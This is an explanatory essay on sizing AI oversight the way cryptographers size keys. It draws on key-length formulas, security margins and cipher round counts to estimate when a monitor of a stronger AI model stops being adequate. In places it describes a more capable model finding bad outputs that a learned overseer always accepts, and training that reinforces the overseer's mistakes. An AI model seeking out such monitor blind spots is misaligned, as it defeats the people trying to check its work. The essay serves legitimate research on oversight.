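# Sizing AI Oversight with Security Margins, as Cryptographers Size Keys

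## The question and the concepts it needs

Overseeing an AI system means checking what it produces or does before anyone relies on the result. The checker can be a person, an ordinary program, another trained model or some combination, and its builders can test it only against models that already exist. Suppose a company finds that its monitor catches 98% of the harmful changes its coding agent makes. A year later, the company uses the same monitor on a more capable agent. The 98% rate was measured on the old agent, and nobody knows what the rate is for the new one.

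Cryptographers, who design methods for keeping information secret and for proving where it came from, face a version of this problem whenever they choose a key. A medical record may have to stay secret for the patient's lifetime, against attackers whose computers nobody has built yet. The usual answer is to estimate what an attacker will be able to do years ahead, add a margin, and fix a date by which users must move to something stronger. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, did the estimate in a few lines. They judged that a key of 75 bits would hold off even an intelligence agency in late 1995. Computing power per dollar was doubling about every 18 months, so a key that had to last 20 years needed some 14 bits more, and they recommended at least 90. (Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul later worked the same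 idea up into a full model.)

AI oversight has no established routine of this kind. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that US regulators set numerical limits for other dangerous technologies: a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour for aircraft, and a frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 per year for nuclear reactors. Guarantees for chains of AI models, in which each model oversees a stronger one, have mostly been qualitative. It is an open question whether developers could size oversight as cryptographers size keys, and predict before the next model arrives how long a given overseer will stay good enough. Discussing this question requires some vocabulary from both fields.

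### Ciphers, keys and the work of breaking them

A cipher is a procedure that scrambles a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext. The key is a secret number that controls the scrambling, and anyone who holds it can undo the scrambling. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the key to the combination of a safe. A burglar who cannot feel or hear the lock's inner workings has to dial one combination after another. The same attack on a cipher is to try every key until one works, which is called exhaustive search or brute force.

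A computer stores the key as a string of bits, each either 0 or 1. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the search. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about a trillion, and an attacker has to try half of them on average. That was already too few to be secure in 1995, when two French graduate students recovered such a key within days on idle university computers. Blaze and colleagues calculated that a $400 add-on card would find a 40-bit key in five hours. The same card would need 38 years to find the 56-bit key of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's cipher since the 1970s, because 16 extra bits multiply the work by 65,536.

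Most modern ciphers get their strength from repeating a fairly simple transformation of the data, mixing in fresh material from the key each time. Each repetition is called a round. With too few rounds, patterns still link the output to the input, and an attacker can use them to find the key with less work than exhaustive search. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST picked in 2000 to succeed DES, uses 10 rounds with a 128-bit key.

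A hash function turns an input of any length into a short value that serves as its fingerprint. Nobody should be able to find two inputs with the same fingerprint, or an input that matches a fingerprint fixed beforehand. A public-key scheme encrypts with a key that the owner can publish and decrypts with one that stays private, while a symmetric cipher such as AES uses a single secret key for both. Every known public-key scheme has some attack faster than exhaustive search, so its keys must be much longer. Barker and Barker estimate that a 3,072-bit key for RSA, the best-known public-key scheme, gives about as much protection as a 128-bit AES key.

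Key length is therefore a poor way to compare schemes, so cryptographers compare security levels instead. Under NIST's glossary entry for *security strength*, a scheme offers n bits of security if breaking it takes about 2^n operations. For a sense of scale, the world's Bitcoin miners were computing about 2^74 hashes every ten minutes in early 2020, according to *Too Much Crypto* (Aumasson, 2020). At that rate, 2^80 operations would take them eleven hours, and 2^128 would take more than 200 billion years.

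All of this holds only until someone finds a better attack. No one can reliably tell by examining a cipher whether a shortcut exists. Blaze and colleagues assumed for their calculation that there was none, but warned that cryptographers regard this assumption as rash. A structural break is a new attack that exploits the design of a scheme and removes much or all of its strength at once. Aumasson mentions one family of elliptic curves, the mathematical objects behind many public-key schemes, whose security level fell from 128 bits to 59. At one bit every 18 months, faster hardware would have taken about a century to reduce security by that much.

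### Overseers and what they miss

On the AI side, the overseen model is the system whose outputs or actions someone wants checked, and the overseer is whatever checks them. A learned verifier is an overseer that is itself a model, trained to judge whether a proof, a program or an answer is correct or acceptable. Because it learned from examples, no one has written down the rule it uses to accept or reject.

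The miss rate is the share of bad outputs that the overseer wrongly accepts. If testers plant 1,000 bad outputs and the overseer accepts 20, the miss rate is 2%. An overseer that rejected everything would have a miss rate of zero but would be useless, so the miss rate has to be reported with a figure for false alarms. The capability gap is the difference in general ability between the overseen model and its overseer. It widens whenever developers upgrade the model but not the overseer.

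Some checkers are reliable regardless of the gap. They have soundness, which means they reject false claims, apart from a bounded error, however capable the party making them is. For example, a program can check a claim that two numbers are the factors of a third by multiplying them. A learned verifier has no such guarantee. Its miss rate is measured on particular outputs from particular models, so sizing is mostly a problem for overseers of this kind.

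### Three forms of margin

A security margin is the distance between what the best known attack can do and what would break the deployed scheme. Cryptographers measure that distance in at least three ways and use the same term for all of them.

One kind of margin is extra work for the attacker, measured in bits. If an attacker can perform 2^75 operations and the scheme takes 2^90 to break, the margin is 15 bits, a factor of 32,768 in work. By the 1996 figures, an agency with $300 million to spend on custom chips would have needed about 70 days to search a 75-bit key, and so more than 6,000 years for a 90-bit key. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, the same money buys about 10,000 times as much computing after 20 years. By the end of 2015, the 90-bit search would therefore take about seven months, and nearly all of the margin would be gone. The margin was still large enough,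 because the secret only had to last 20 years.

Margin can also take the form of extra strength in the design. For ciphers this means extra rounds. Aumasson defines the security margin as the number of rounds the designers specified minus the number known to be insufficient. AES with a 128-bit key has 10 rounds, and the best attack he lists that is much faster than exhaustive search reaches 7, which leaves a margin of 3. ChaCha, a cipher that protects much web traffic, has 20 rounds, and attacks have reached 7, which leaves 13. A number of rounds can count as insufficient even if the attack on it is impractical. The attack on 7 rounds of AES needs about 2^99 encryptions, more than anyone will ever run. The attacks that count toward this margin are mostly theoretical, and they measure how far analysts have got in understanding the design.

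The third form of margin is time. A scheme's lifetime is how long it must keep working, and its retirement date, fixed in advance, is the date after which nobody may use it. The margin is the number of years between retirement and the expected break. If analysts expect attackers to break a cipher around 2058 and the standards body retires it at the end of 2050, the margin is eight years. If data must stay secret for years, encryption has to stop before the cipher's lifetime ends. Barker and Barker give the example of a cipher whose security lifetime ends on 31 December 2050. An organisation whose data must stay secret for ten years should stop encrypting with it on 31 December 2040. Any margin still begins in 2051, because the ten years before that are needed to keep the last encrypted data secret.

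A security margin in bits can be converted into years by assuming a growth rate for attackers' computing power. At 18 months per bit, 15 bits are worth about 22 years. A margin in rounds is harder to convert. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001) compared the AES candidates for NIST in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*. They found it difficult to extrapolate from attacks on shortened versions to the full ciphers, because a cipher can be secure with n rounds and vulnerable with one fewer. They still thought it prudent to favour designs with larger margins. By then, attacks had succeeded against 6 or 7 of the eventual winner's 10 rounds and at most 9 of the 32 rounds in its rival Serpent.

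### Safety factors and confidence intervals

Engineers also build things stronger than they need to be, but the resemblance can mislead. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 is calculated to carry twice the largest load it will meet. For large aircraft, the US Code of Federal Regulations sets the factor at 1.5 unless another rule specifies a different one (*Factor of safety*, 2010). If engineers expect a part to bear at most 100 tonnes, they design it for 150. According to NASA, the number has no single origin. Aircraft designed to roughly that factor were flying safely, and builders settled on it as they gathered flight data and gained experience with higher speeds and new materials.

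Experience could settle the matter because wind does not adapt to the design of a wing. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, lists what safety factors are meant to cover: heavier loads than foreseen, worse materials, imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. The list does not include an opponent who examines the finished structure and attacks its weakest point, as a cryptographic attacker does using the published design. A model trained to win an overseer's approval adapts too, since training reinforces whatever the overseer accepts, including what it accepts by mistake. The distinction is not perfectly clean. Hansson notes that drivers of cars with better brakes have driven faster or braked later, so the load sometimes responds to the design even in ordinary engineering. Cryptographers also face unknown failure mechanisms, the fourth item on his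 list.

The terms also overlap. Hansson reserves "safety factor" for a ratio and "safety margin" for a difference, but a margin in bits is a difference between two exponents and therefore a ratio between two amounts of work. Some analysts of the AES candidates used "safety factor" for a cipher's full number of rounds divided by the largest number of rounds attacked.

A confidence interval differs from a security margin because it covers only the error that comes from sampling. For the overseer that passed 20 of 1,000 planted outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 1% to 3%, and a hundred times as many tests would narrow it to a few tenths of a percentage point. But the interval assumes that future bad outputs will resemble the ones in the test, and those from a more capable model may not. Hansson makes the same point about machine parts, where even a failure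 rate that engineers know well from experience may not apply in a new setting. More testing against this year's model gives a more precise miss rate for that model, but a security margin is meant to allow for next year's model.

### What sizing oversight would require

In an invented example, developers rate models in points, and the overseer and the model it oversees start with the same rating. The overseer's miss rate is 2% when the gap is zero and reaches 5%, the most the developers will tolerate, when the gap is 100 points. New models gain 10 points a month, so the overseer becomes inadequate after ten months. The developers want a margin of two months, or 20 points, so they set the retirement date at month eight. If a replacement takes four months to build and test, they have to start work on it by month four.

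Each step of this relies on something that cryptographers have, at least in part. The first is a scale for capability. Cryptographers count operations, which are a natural unit, but Barker and Barker report that advances in attacks and the prospect of quantum computers have cast doubt on using a single number for every type of algorithm. For newer schemes, NIST instead asks whether an attacker would need at least the resources required to break a reference scheme, such as AES with a 128-bit key. General ability in an AI model has no obvious unit. Engels and colleagues use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, and call them an imperfect proxy.

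The method also needs a forecast on that scale. In the example, if the gain were 15 points a month instead of 10, the overseer would reach its limit before the end of month seven, and the retirement date at month eight would be too late. The 1996 estimate of key lengths likewise depended on the 18-month doubling.

The calculation also needs a curve relating capability gap to miss rate. For exhaustive search, the corresponding curve follows from arithmetic: an attacker who can try one key in a thousand has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, and each additional key bit halves that chance. For overseers, researchers have to measure the curve, as Engels and colleagues attempt with games in which a weaker model tries to catch a stronger one, and then extend it to gaps no one has yet been able to test. The example assumed a smooth rise from 2% to 5%. The counterpart of a structural break would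 be the overseen model finding, at a gap of 60 points, a kind of bad output that the overseer always accepts. The miss rate could then jump within days, and two months of margin would give no protection.

Last, a replacement has to be ready in time. Barker and Barker tell organisations to plan the move to a new algorithm early enough to finish before the old one expires, and to build systems that let them swap algorithms without interrupting service. They also warn that a newly discovered weakness can shorten a security lifetime. In cryptography the replacement is often a longer key for the same cipher, or an algorithm that analysts have already studied for years. A developer who retires an overseer needs a stronger one they can trust by the retirement date, and may have to build it while the model it will check is still in training.

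## How key lengths are chosen by projecting the attacker

Before choosing a key length, a cryptographer has to decide whom the key should keep out. In 1996, Blaze and colleagues sorted attackers by budget, from a hacker with no money to an intelligence agency with $300 million. They arrived at their 90 bits by working out how many keys each attacker could search with the hardware of the day. Later authors turned the same reasoning into formulas.

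### Attackers sorted by budget

A hacker without money had to borrow idle time on other people's computers. For $200, anyone could buy a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that its owner can reconfigure for a single task, and test 30 million DES keys per second, about 1,000 times as many as a PC could. A custom chip tested 200 million keys per second and cost $10, but the buyer had to pay engineers to design it and then order in bulk. Separate machines can search separate parts of the key range, so an attacker who spends twice as much on machines finds the key in half the time.

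| Attacker | Budget | Average time to find a 56-bit key | Bits needed in late 1995 | Bits needed 20 years on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker, borrowed computer time | almost nothing | infeasible | 45 | 59 |
| Hacker, one FPGA card | $400 | 38 years | 50 | 64 |
| Small business | $10,000 | 18 months | 55 | 69 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 19 days (FPGAs) or 3 hours (custom chips) | 60 | 74 |
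| Large company | $10 million | 13 hours (FPGAs) or 6 minutes (custom chips) | 70 | 84 |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 12 seconds (custom chips) | 75 | 89 |

The last column adds the 14 bits for faster hardware to every row. Blaze and colleagues added them only to the agency's row, and recommended the resulting 90 bits to everybody. Encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key, so matching the key length to the value of the secret saves little.

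They stated no general rule for how long a key must hold out. Their search times imply that the small business would have needed about nine months to find a 55-bit key, while the agency would have needed only 70 days to find a 75-bit key. The corporate department would have needed ten months to find a 60-bit key with FPGAs, but two days with custom chips bought on the same budget. They did explain why 70 days was enough against the agency. At that rate, its machine would recover five keys a year at about $19 million each, and few secrets are worth that much.

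Their hardware projection held up well. They expected that in ten years $10,000 would be enough to find a DES key in under a week. Smart and Thomé (2021) report in *History of Cryptographic Key Sizes* that a machine of about that price took 6.4 days in 2006.

### The four inputs of Lenstra and Verheul

Lenstra and Verheul complained in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001) that readers of key length advice often could not tell what premises, other than marketability, lay behind it. They wrote each of their own assumptions as a number that the user could change, and computed the key lengths mechanically from those numbers. The numbers fall under four headings: lifetime, security margin, computing environment and cryptanalysis (the study of how to break ciphers).

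| Symbol | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| y | year until which the protection must last | the user's choice |
| s | year until which the user was willing to trust DES | 1982 |
| m | months in which computing power doubles | 18 |
| t | 1 if m refers to computing power per dollar, 0 if it holds whatever the price | 1 |
| b | years in which attackers' budgets double | 10 |
| r | months in which attacks on RSA become twice as effective | 18 |
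| c | the same for elliptic curves, with 0 for no progress | 0 |
| v | how many times slower than DES the chosen cipher runs | 1 |

Users choose the lifetime, because they know how long their data will matter. The margin is harder to choose because it requires a definition of "sufficiently infeasible". Lenstra and Verheul rejected the option of calling a key secure if breaking it would take a million times as much work as breaking the largest key broken so far. A million is arbitrary, some schemes had no broken key to use as a baseline, and some users will always want a different margin.

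They also distrusted the records, asking, "Does anyone seriously believe that published attacks represent the state of the art?" They told a story about Michael Wiener, who in 1993 presented a design for a $1 million machine that would find a DES key in 3.5 hours. Someone at the conference praised the work and offered him a similar machine at 85% of the price, though it was already five years old. So they did not take the fact that researchers had factored a 512-bit RSA key only in 1999 as evidence that 1,024-bit keys would be safe for a while. They used published attacks only to measure how much computing an attack takes.

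Instead, they defined the margin as a date, the year s until which the user was willing to trust DES. The US government introduced DES in 1977 and planned to review it every five years, so they assumed that it was good enough for business until 1982. Finding a DES key takes about 500,000 Mips Years, where a Mips Year is the work a VAX 11/780 minicomputer does in a year. (A PC of 1999 would have needed about 1,100 years.) Using 1982 as the default therefore means assuming that 500,000 Mips Years were out of a commercial attacker's reach that year. It doesn't imply that DES became breakable in 1983, because a responsible user stops trusting a cipher well before expecting it to fail. The model carries whatever gap DES had in 1982 forward to year y.

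Setting the margin by a date is also practical, because a company may not know how many bits of margin it wants but may well remember when it stopped using DES. Basing the margin on trust in DES accounts for lucky attackers too, because anyone who relied on DES had accepted the chance that a partial search would find the key. Other schemes carry no more of this risk, since a tenth of the work against an elliptic-curve key gives only a 1% chance of success, and the main attack on RSA yields nothing until it is complete.

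The projection of the computing environment combines the 18-month doubling of computing power per dollar with growth in attackers' budgets. It assumes that budgets double every ten years, based on US gross national product, which rose from $1,630 billion in 1975 to $4,180 billion in 1985 and $7,269 billion in 1995. Over a decade, hardware improves by a factor of about 100 and budgets grow by a factor of 2, so the attacker's computing power grows by a factor of about 200. The 500,000 Mips Years of 1982 therefore become 100 million in 1992, 20 billion in 2002 and 4 trillion in 2012.

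They tested the hardware rate on designs for DES-cracking machines. A 1980 design implied that a $1 million machine would take 100 days. Thirteen years of doubling would cut that to about six hours, close to the 3.5 hours of Wiener's design. The rate was less accurate for 1998, when engineers built a machine that was 24 times slower than projected. Lenstra and Verheul attributed this to the machine's small scale, since at a budget of $130,000 each doubling of spending would have quadrupled the speed.

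The assumed rate of progress in cryptanalysis depends on the type of scheme. For symmetric ciphers it is zero, on the grounds that users would replace any cipher that turned out to have a shortcut. For RSA the assumption is steady progress, and for elliptic curves it is no progress by default.

### Working out a symmetric key

At one doubling every 18 months, hardware adds 12/18 of a bit per year, and budgets add another tenth. With the default settings, the formula for a symmetric key is:

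bits needed in year y = 56 + (y − 1982)(12/18 + 1/10)

For 2010, 28 years after 1982, hardware adds 18.7 bits and budgets add 2.8 to the 56-bit starting point. The total is 77.5, so the key needs 78 bits. For 2026, hardware adds 29.3 bits and budgets add 4.4, for a total of 89.7, which rounds up to 90. Blaze and colleagues had recommended 90 bits for 2015, when the formula requires only 82. They based their figure on what an intelligence agency could do, while Lenstra and Verheul based theirs on the level of security businesses had accepted.

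Because every input is explicit, anyone can see how much each one affects the answer. The 90 bits needed for 2026 drop to 80 if the user trusted DES until 1995, or to 86 if budgets don't grow. Over such a long span, the doubling time matters more than either. Shortening it from 18 months to 12 would raise the requirement to 105 bits, and lengthening it to 24 would lower it to 83.

### RSA and elliptic curves

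An RSA key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can break it. The fastest published method for large keys is the number field sieve. For a number n, its work grows roughly in proportion to

L(n) = exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is much slower growth than for exhaustive search: a 1,024-bit RSA key needs about 27 extra bits to double the attacker's work.

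Lenstra and Verheul calibrated the curve to the 512-bit key that researchers factored in 1999 with just under 10,000 Mips Years of computing. To size a key for 2010, they started with the work that would be infeasible in that year, 1.45 trillion Mips Years. If attacks become twice as effective every r = 18 months, eleven years of progress make them about 160 times as effective. Breaking the key by the methods of 1999 must therefore take 160 × 1.45 trillion, or about 230 trillion, Mips Years. That is 23 billion times the work of the 512-bit attack, and L(n) reaches this multiple at 1,369 bits.

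Without r, the same calculation gives only about 1,140 bits for 2010. For 2026 it gives about 1,530, compared with 2,236 when r is included. Nearly a third of the 2026 key length allows for mathematics that nobody had published in 1999.

| Year | Symmetric | RSA | RSA at equal cost | Elliptic curve, c = 0 | Elliptic curve, c = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 72 | 1,028 | 768 | 135 | 139 |
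| 2010 | 78 | 1,369 | 1,056 | 146 | 160 |
| 2020 | 86 | 1,881 | 1,472 | 161 | 188 |
| 2026 | 90 | 2,236 | 1,792 | 170 | 205 |
| 2050 | 109 | 4,047 | 3,392 | 206 | 272 |

The default for r is based on the history of factoring since the early 1970s. Over 25 years, repeated mathematical improvements had helped attackers about as much as faster hardware had. Lenstra and Verheul checked the setting by replacing the 1999 anchor with older results, a 333-bit number factored in 1988 and a 429-bit number factored in 1994, and the table barely changed. The rate therefore fits the eleven years from 1988 to 1999, which supports a projection to 2010 fairly well but one to 2050 only weakly.

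For elliptic curves, the best attack takes about the square root of the number of possible keys, so two extra bits double the work. New mathematics had barely weakened well-chosen curves, so c = 0. Some researchers thought the curves were too new to trust, and the last column, which assumes progress as fast as for RSA, is for readers who agree. The longer keys may not protect them, though. Lenstra and Verheul feared that any real advance against elliptic curves would be fatal, in which case 35 more bits in 2026 would make no difference.

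### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is the chance of a structural break, because its parameters cover only steady progress. Lenstra and Verheul named two such breaks. In the 1980s a new type of attack wiped out the popular public-key systems based on the knapsack problem, and in the late 1990s three groups independently showed how to break a special class of elliptic curves easily. Lenstra and Verheul restricted their paper to schemes for which experts thought such a break unlikely. They also set aside quantum computers, which would make every public-key scheme in the table insecure, and assumed that special-purpose machines would not noticeably speed up factoring.

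The extrapolation for RSA also has a weakness. The formula for L(n) omits a correction term that shrinks to zero only as n grows without limit. According to Smart and Thomé, the team that factored a 129-digit challenge number in 1994 had warned that this term is neither zero nor constant, so ignoring it "hardly makes sense". Cryptographers ignored it anyway, with some care, because they needed some way to choose key sizes.

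In Lenstra and Verheul's experience, nearly all failures come from flawed protocols or poor passwords, not from key length. They described networks that let users pick 14-character passwords but split each one into two halves and encrypted them separately. An attacker could work on each half alone, so the effective length was seven.

### Lenstra's revision of 2004

Lenstra simplified the model in *Key Lengths* (2004). He dropped the growth of budgets and measured attacks in dollar-days, the price of the equipment multiplied by the days it has to run. A $50 million machine that finds a key in two days costs 100 million dollar-days, and so does a $100 million machine that needs one day. That was the estimate for DES in 1980. Two years of cheaper hardware brought it down to 40 million by 1982, and Lenstra called a scheme adequate until a given year if breaking it in that year would still cost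 about 40 million dollar-days. For symmetric ciphers this gives a shorter formula:

bits needed in year y = 56 + 2(y − 1982)/3

The result is 75 bits for 2010 and 86 for 2026, three and four fewer than before. By the same formula, 80 bits are enough until 2018 and 128 bits until 2090, although Lenstra thought it unreasonable to use the formula beyond about 2050. Blaze and colleagues had recommended 90 bits for protection until 2016. Lenstra's formula gives just under 79 for that year, so he called their advice conservative and told readers to follow it without hesitation.

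For RSA, Lenstra assumed that equipment halves in price every 18 months and that better algorithms halve the work every 18 months, so the cost of factoring a given number halves every nine. His new starting point was a proposed machine that would factor a 1,024-bit key in a year for at most $1 million, or at most 400 million dollar-days in 2004. That was ten times the threshold, so a 1,024-bit key would stay above it for two and a half years. He estimated that a key for 2030 needs between 1,698 and 2,064 bits, depending on which version of the sieve turns out cheaper for large numbers. The 2001 table has 2,493 bits for that year. The recommendation fell by at least 400 bits, although he kept the growth rates for hardware and algorithms, because he changed the unit, the starting point and the treatment of budgets.

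He also acknowledged that the two rates behave differently. Moore's law may be a self-fulfilling prophecy, since chip makers plan their work to keep up with it, but nothing comparable regulates the pace of cryptanalysis. When analysts find a flaw in a symmetric cipher, its designers can often fix it with a small change, or users can switch to one of many equivalents. Public-key schemes have few substitutes, so a longer key may be the only available response.

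### Levels set by expert judgment

Smart and Thomé write that sizing keys "is not an exact science". It requires a stable understanding of the best attack, a good estimate of how the computation it needs grows, and data from some large computations. Several official and community recommendations followed the work of Lenstra and Verheul. The most influential from the research community were the reports of the European ECRYPT projects, published between 2004 and 2018. *GAUGE* (Gupta and Rana, 2026) describes these reports as condensing expert judgment into single recommendations.

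ECRYPT's levels are round numbers that cover long periods. Its 2018 report gives 80 bits for legacy systems that users should retire as soon as possible, 128 bits for the near term (up to 2026), and 256 bits for anything beyond that. The matching RSA keys have 1,024, 3,072 and 15,360 bits.

National agencies do not agree with one another. Giry (2020), in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, a website that compares such advice, lists these minimums:

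| Source | Period | Symmetric key | RSA key |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 2019–2030 | 112 | 2,048 |
| ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency | 2021–2030 | 128 | 2,048 |
| BSI, the German cybersecurity agency | 2023–2026 | 128 | 3,000 |

(In a later draft of its guide, NIST (2025) proposed moving the time frames to a separate document.)

For symmetric keys, these minimums are far above what the 2001 formula requires, by which 112 bits would last until 2055 and 128 bits until 2075. But for RSA, the 2,048 bits that NIST and ANSSI accept until 2030 are well below the 2,493 in the 2001 table, and slightly below the 2,064 in Lenstra's more cautious estimate of 2004. Speed probably explains much of this difference. A longer symmetric key requires little extra computation, while tripling the length of an RSA key makes it 9 to 27 times slower to use, according to Lenstra and Verheul.

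The German levels also show that judgments about security change unevenly. In the 2015 edition of its guideline, BSI aimed for 100 bits for systems in use until the end of 2021, according to *BSI Guidelines*, a wiki page of the GnuPG encryption software project. Two years later, the agency set the level for the period after 2022 at 120 bits, according to the change history in BSI's *Kryptographische Verfahren* (2023). Under the 2001 formula, growth in attackers' hardware and budgets takes 26 years to offset 20 bits, so that growth alone cannot explain the increase. BSI calls the guideline "an assessment of the security of selected cryptographic mechanisms".

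With a formula, a critic can change any input they disagree with and recompute the key length. A committee can consider factors that a formula has no parameter for, such as a suspicion that a scheme is too new to trust, but an outsider cannot easily tell how much such suspicions affected the recommended level.

### One number for attacks with different costs

Formulas and committees both express strength as a single number of bits, which requires deciding what to count. Lenstra and Verheul faced this decision with RSA, because special chips can search symmetric keys cheaply, while factoring needs ordinary computers with plenty of memory. Taking $100 as the price of a stripped-down PC, they estimated that the same amount of computing costs up to 2,600 times as much on PCs as on special chips, though they advised readers to take this figure "with a large grain of salt". Their table therefore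 includes a second, shorter RSA key for each year, which costs as much to attack as the symmetric key beside it. For 2026, the two RSA keys are 2,236 and 1,792 bits long.

Gupta and Rana turn this difficulty into a general objection. Their main example is ML-KEM-768, a public-key scheme that NIST standardised to resist quantum computers. NIST places it in a security category defined by comparison with AES using a 192-bit key. The best known attack on ML-KEM-768 takes about 2^186 steps and about 2^132 units of memory, whereas searching for an AES key needs almost no memory.

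| What the analyst counts | ML-KEM-768 | AES-192 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps on an ordinary computer | 186 | 192 | −6 |
| Steps multiplied by memory | 318 | 192 | +126 |
| Steps on an ideal quantum computer | 169 | 96 | +73 |

Each of these conventions has defenders in the literature, but the first puts ML-KEM-768 below its yardstick and the other two put it far above. Giving memory even a small weight reverses the order. If each bit of memory counts as a fraction w of a bit of time, the scheme's level is 186 + 132w, which passes 192 when w reaches about 4.5%. Gupta and Rana prove that when two schemes change places between conventions, no single ranking can be right under every convention, because whichever scheme the ranking puts first, some convention puts it second.

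NIST's newer labels avoid part of the problem by specifying the standard of comparison. In slides, Regenscheid (2026) of NIST rates 3,072-bit RSA as "Classical-128" but puts a post-quantum signature scheme in "Category 2", whose reference is the hash function SHA3-256. An analyst still has to choose a convention before comparing the scheme with the reference.

The objection matters less for sizing keys than for ranking. Even the lowest of the three figures for ML-KEM-768, 169 bits, is far above the roughly 90 bits that the formulas require for 2026. To size a key, an analyst has to measure the attack and the attacker's resources in the same unit. Dollar-days work fairly well because the price of the equipment includes its memory. Energy is another possible unit. Smart and Thomé report a proposal by Lenstra and others under which an 80-bit attack takes as much energy as boiling the average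 daily rainfall of the Netherlands, and a 128-bit attack as much as boiling away all the water on the planet.

*GAUGE* also contains evidence against the steady progress that r represents. Between 2008 and 2016, better versions of the attack on schemes like ML-KEM-768 reduced its strength by 78 bits, almost ten bits a year, while the default r for RSA allows for two-thirds of a bit a year. The attack then did not improve for nine years. Gupta and Rana decline to extrapolate from this record, which covers one family of attacks and only a handful of advances.

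They also compiled a history of 22 cryptographic assumptions, including RSA, several hash functions and the knapsack problem. Ten have failed, at ages from 6 to 22 years. A new attack caused each failure, rather than a new way of estimating the resources an old attack needs.

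## How the number of cipher rounds is chosen

A longer key doesn't protect against a shortcut in the cipher's design. Designers guard against shortcuts with extra rounds, but they have no formula for how many to add.

An extra round, unlike an extra key bit, multiplies the attacker's work by an amount that varies. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) puts the best known attacks on AES at about 2^16 operations for a version cut to 5 rounds, 2^40 for 6 rounds and 2^100 for 7, so the sixth round added 24 bits of security and the seventh added 60. Random-looking output doesn't show that a cipher has enough rounds. In NIST's tests, the output of AES looked random from the third round on, and that of its rival Serpent from the fourth, but analysts could already attack versions of both with more rounds than that.

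Designers therefore shorten their own cipher, find the longest version they can attack, and add rounds beyond it.

### Rounds attacked and rounds added

*The Rijndael Block Cipher*, Daemen and Rijmen's submission of the cipher that became AES, included their own attack on it. The attack took about 2^9 operations against 4 rounds, 2^40 against 5 and 2^72 against 6. They gave the version with a 128-bit key 10 rounds, four more than they could attack. The versions with 192-bit and 256-bit keys have 12 and 14 rounds. Exhaustive search takes longer with a longer key, so slower attacks can still be faster than exhaustive search, and some of those work against more rounds.

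Serpent's designers were far more cautious and specified 32 rounds. They called it the most secure of the finalists and argued that having many more rounds than current attacks required should protect it from future ones. RC6 was also a finalist, and its designers instead estimated that attacks might eventually reach as many as 16 of its 20 rounds. By the end of the competition, analysts had reached 15.

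### Margin against speed in the AES competition

Every round takes time, so a cipher with twice the rounds runs at about half the speed. During the competition, NIST received many requests to add rounds to some candidates, most often RC6 and Rijndael. One suggestion was to use twice as many rounds as the best attack had reached. Under that rule, Rijndael with a 128-bit key would have gone from 10 rounds to 14 and lost more than a quarter of its speed.

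NIST did not change the number of rounds in any of the ciphers, mostly for practical reasons. For some candidates, it was unclear how to derive the key material for additional rounds or how the change would affect the security analysis. Testers would have had to repeat or estimate two sets of speed measurements. The people who wanted more rounds disagreed about how many to add and to which ciphers. The designers had not asked for more, and Daemen and Rijmen had said that their number of rounds "provides a sufficient margin of security".

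| Finalist | Rounds | Rounds attacked by 2000 | NIST's view of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 16 core and 16 mixing | 11 core rounds alone, or 5 core rounds with all the mixing | high |
| RC6 | 20 | 12 to 15 | adequate |
| Rijndael (128-bit key) | 10 | 6 or 7 | adequate |
| Serpent | 32 | 6 to 9 | high |
| Twofish | 16 | 6 | high |

NIST reached these verdicts by judgment, not calculation. It considered MARS's margin high even on the least favourable count, 11 of 16 rounds, which is almost the same proportion as Rijndael's 7 of 10. Rounds of different ciphers are also hard to compare, because one round of Rijndael or Serpent changes a whole word of data, while MARS, RC6 and Twofish need two.

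It was also not obvious which attacks to count. The attack on 7 rounds of Rijndael with a 128-bit key required encrypting nearly every possible block of plaintext. An attack on 9 rounds of the 256-bit version required encryptions under 255 other keys, related to the secret one in a way the attacker chose. A cipher also looks better on this measure if fewer people have tried to attack it. NIST used the number of rounds attacked as a first approximation and called judgments about the security of any unbroken cipher "largely guesswork". It then chose Rijndael, whose margin it considered adequate, over three ciphers whose margins it considered high.

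### The case for fewer rounds

Twenty years later, Aumasson argued that designers had added too many rounds and that the standards should use fewer. He attributed the excess to design competitions, where a team cannot know how good its cipher is and a single attack can eliminate it, so the team picks a high number. Afterwards, he said, almost nobody asks for fewer, because the experts who could make the case have no incentive to promote faster cryptography, and other people lack the confidence to make it.

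Aumasson's main example is Keccak, the hash function that became SHA-3. Its designers submitted it with 18 rounds, then raised this to 24 after analysts found a way to pick inputs whose outputs sum to zero even after all 18 rounds. Aumasson calls this perhaps the most meaningless type of attack ever devised, since it finds neither a key nor a collision. Practical collision attacks on the standard versions of SHA-3 reached only 5 rounds. The designers later cut the number of rounds to 12 in a faster variant.

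He also looked at how attacks had improved over two decades. Between 1998 and 2000 the cost of attacking 6 rounds of AES fell from 2^72 to 2^44, but the attacks did not spread to many more rounds. Against ChaCha, the best attack on 7 rounds went from 2^248 operations in 2008 to 2^235 in 2019. Aumasson concluded that attacks on modern ciphers level off once analysts have tried the standard techniques. He proposed numbers of rounds at which he was confident that nobody would ever find an attack even close to practical:

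| Scheme | Standard rounds | Proposed rounds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES, 128-bit key | 10 | 9 | 1.1× |
| AES, 192-bit key | 12 | 10 | 1.2× |
| AES, 256-bit key | 14 | 11 | 1.3× |
| BLAKE2b (hash function) | 12 | 8 | 1.5× |
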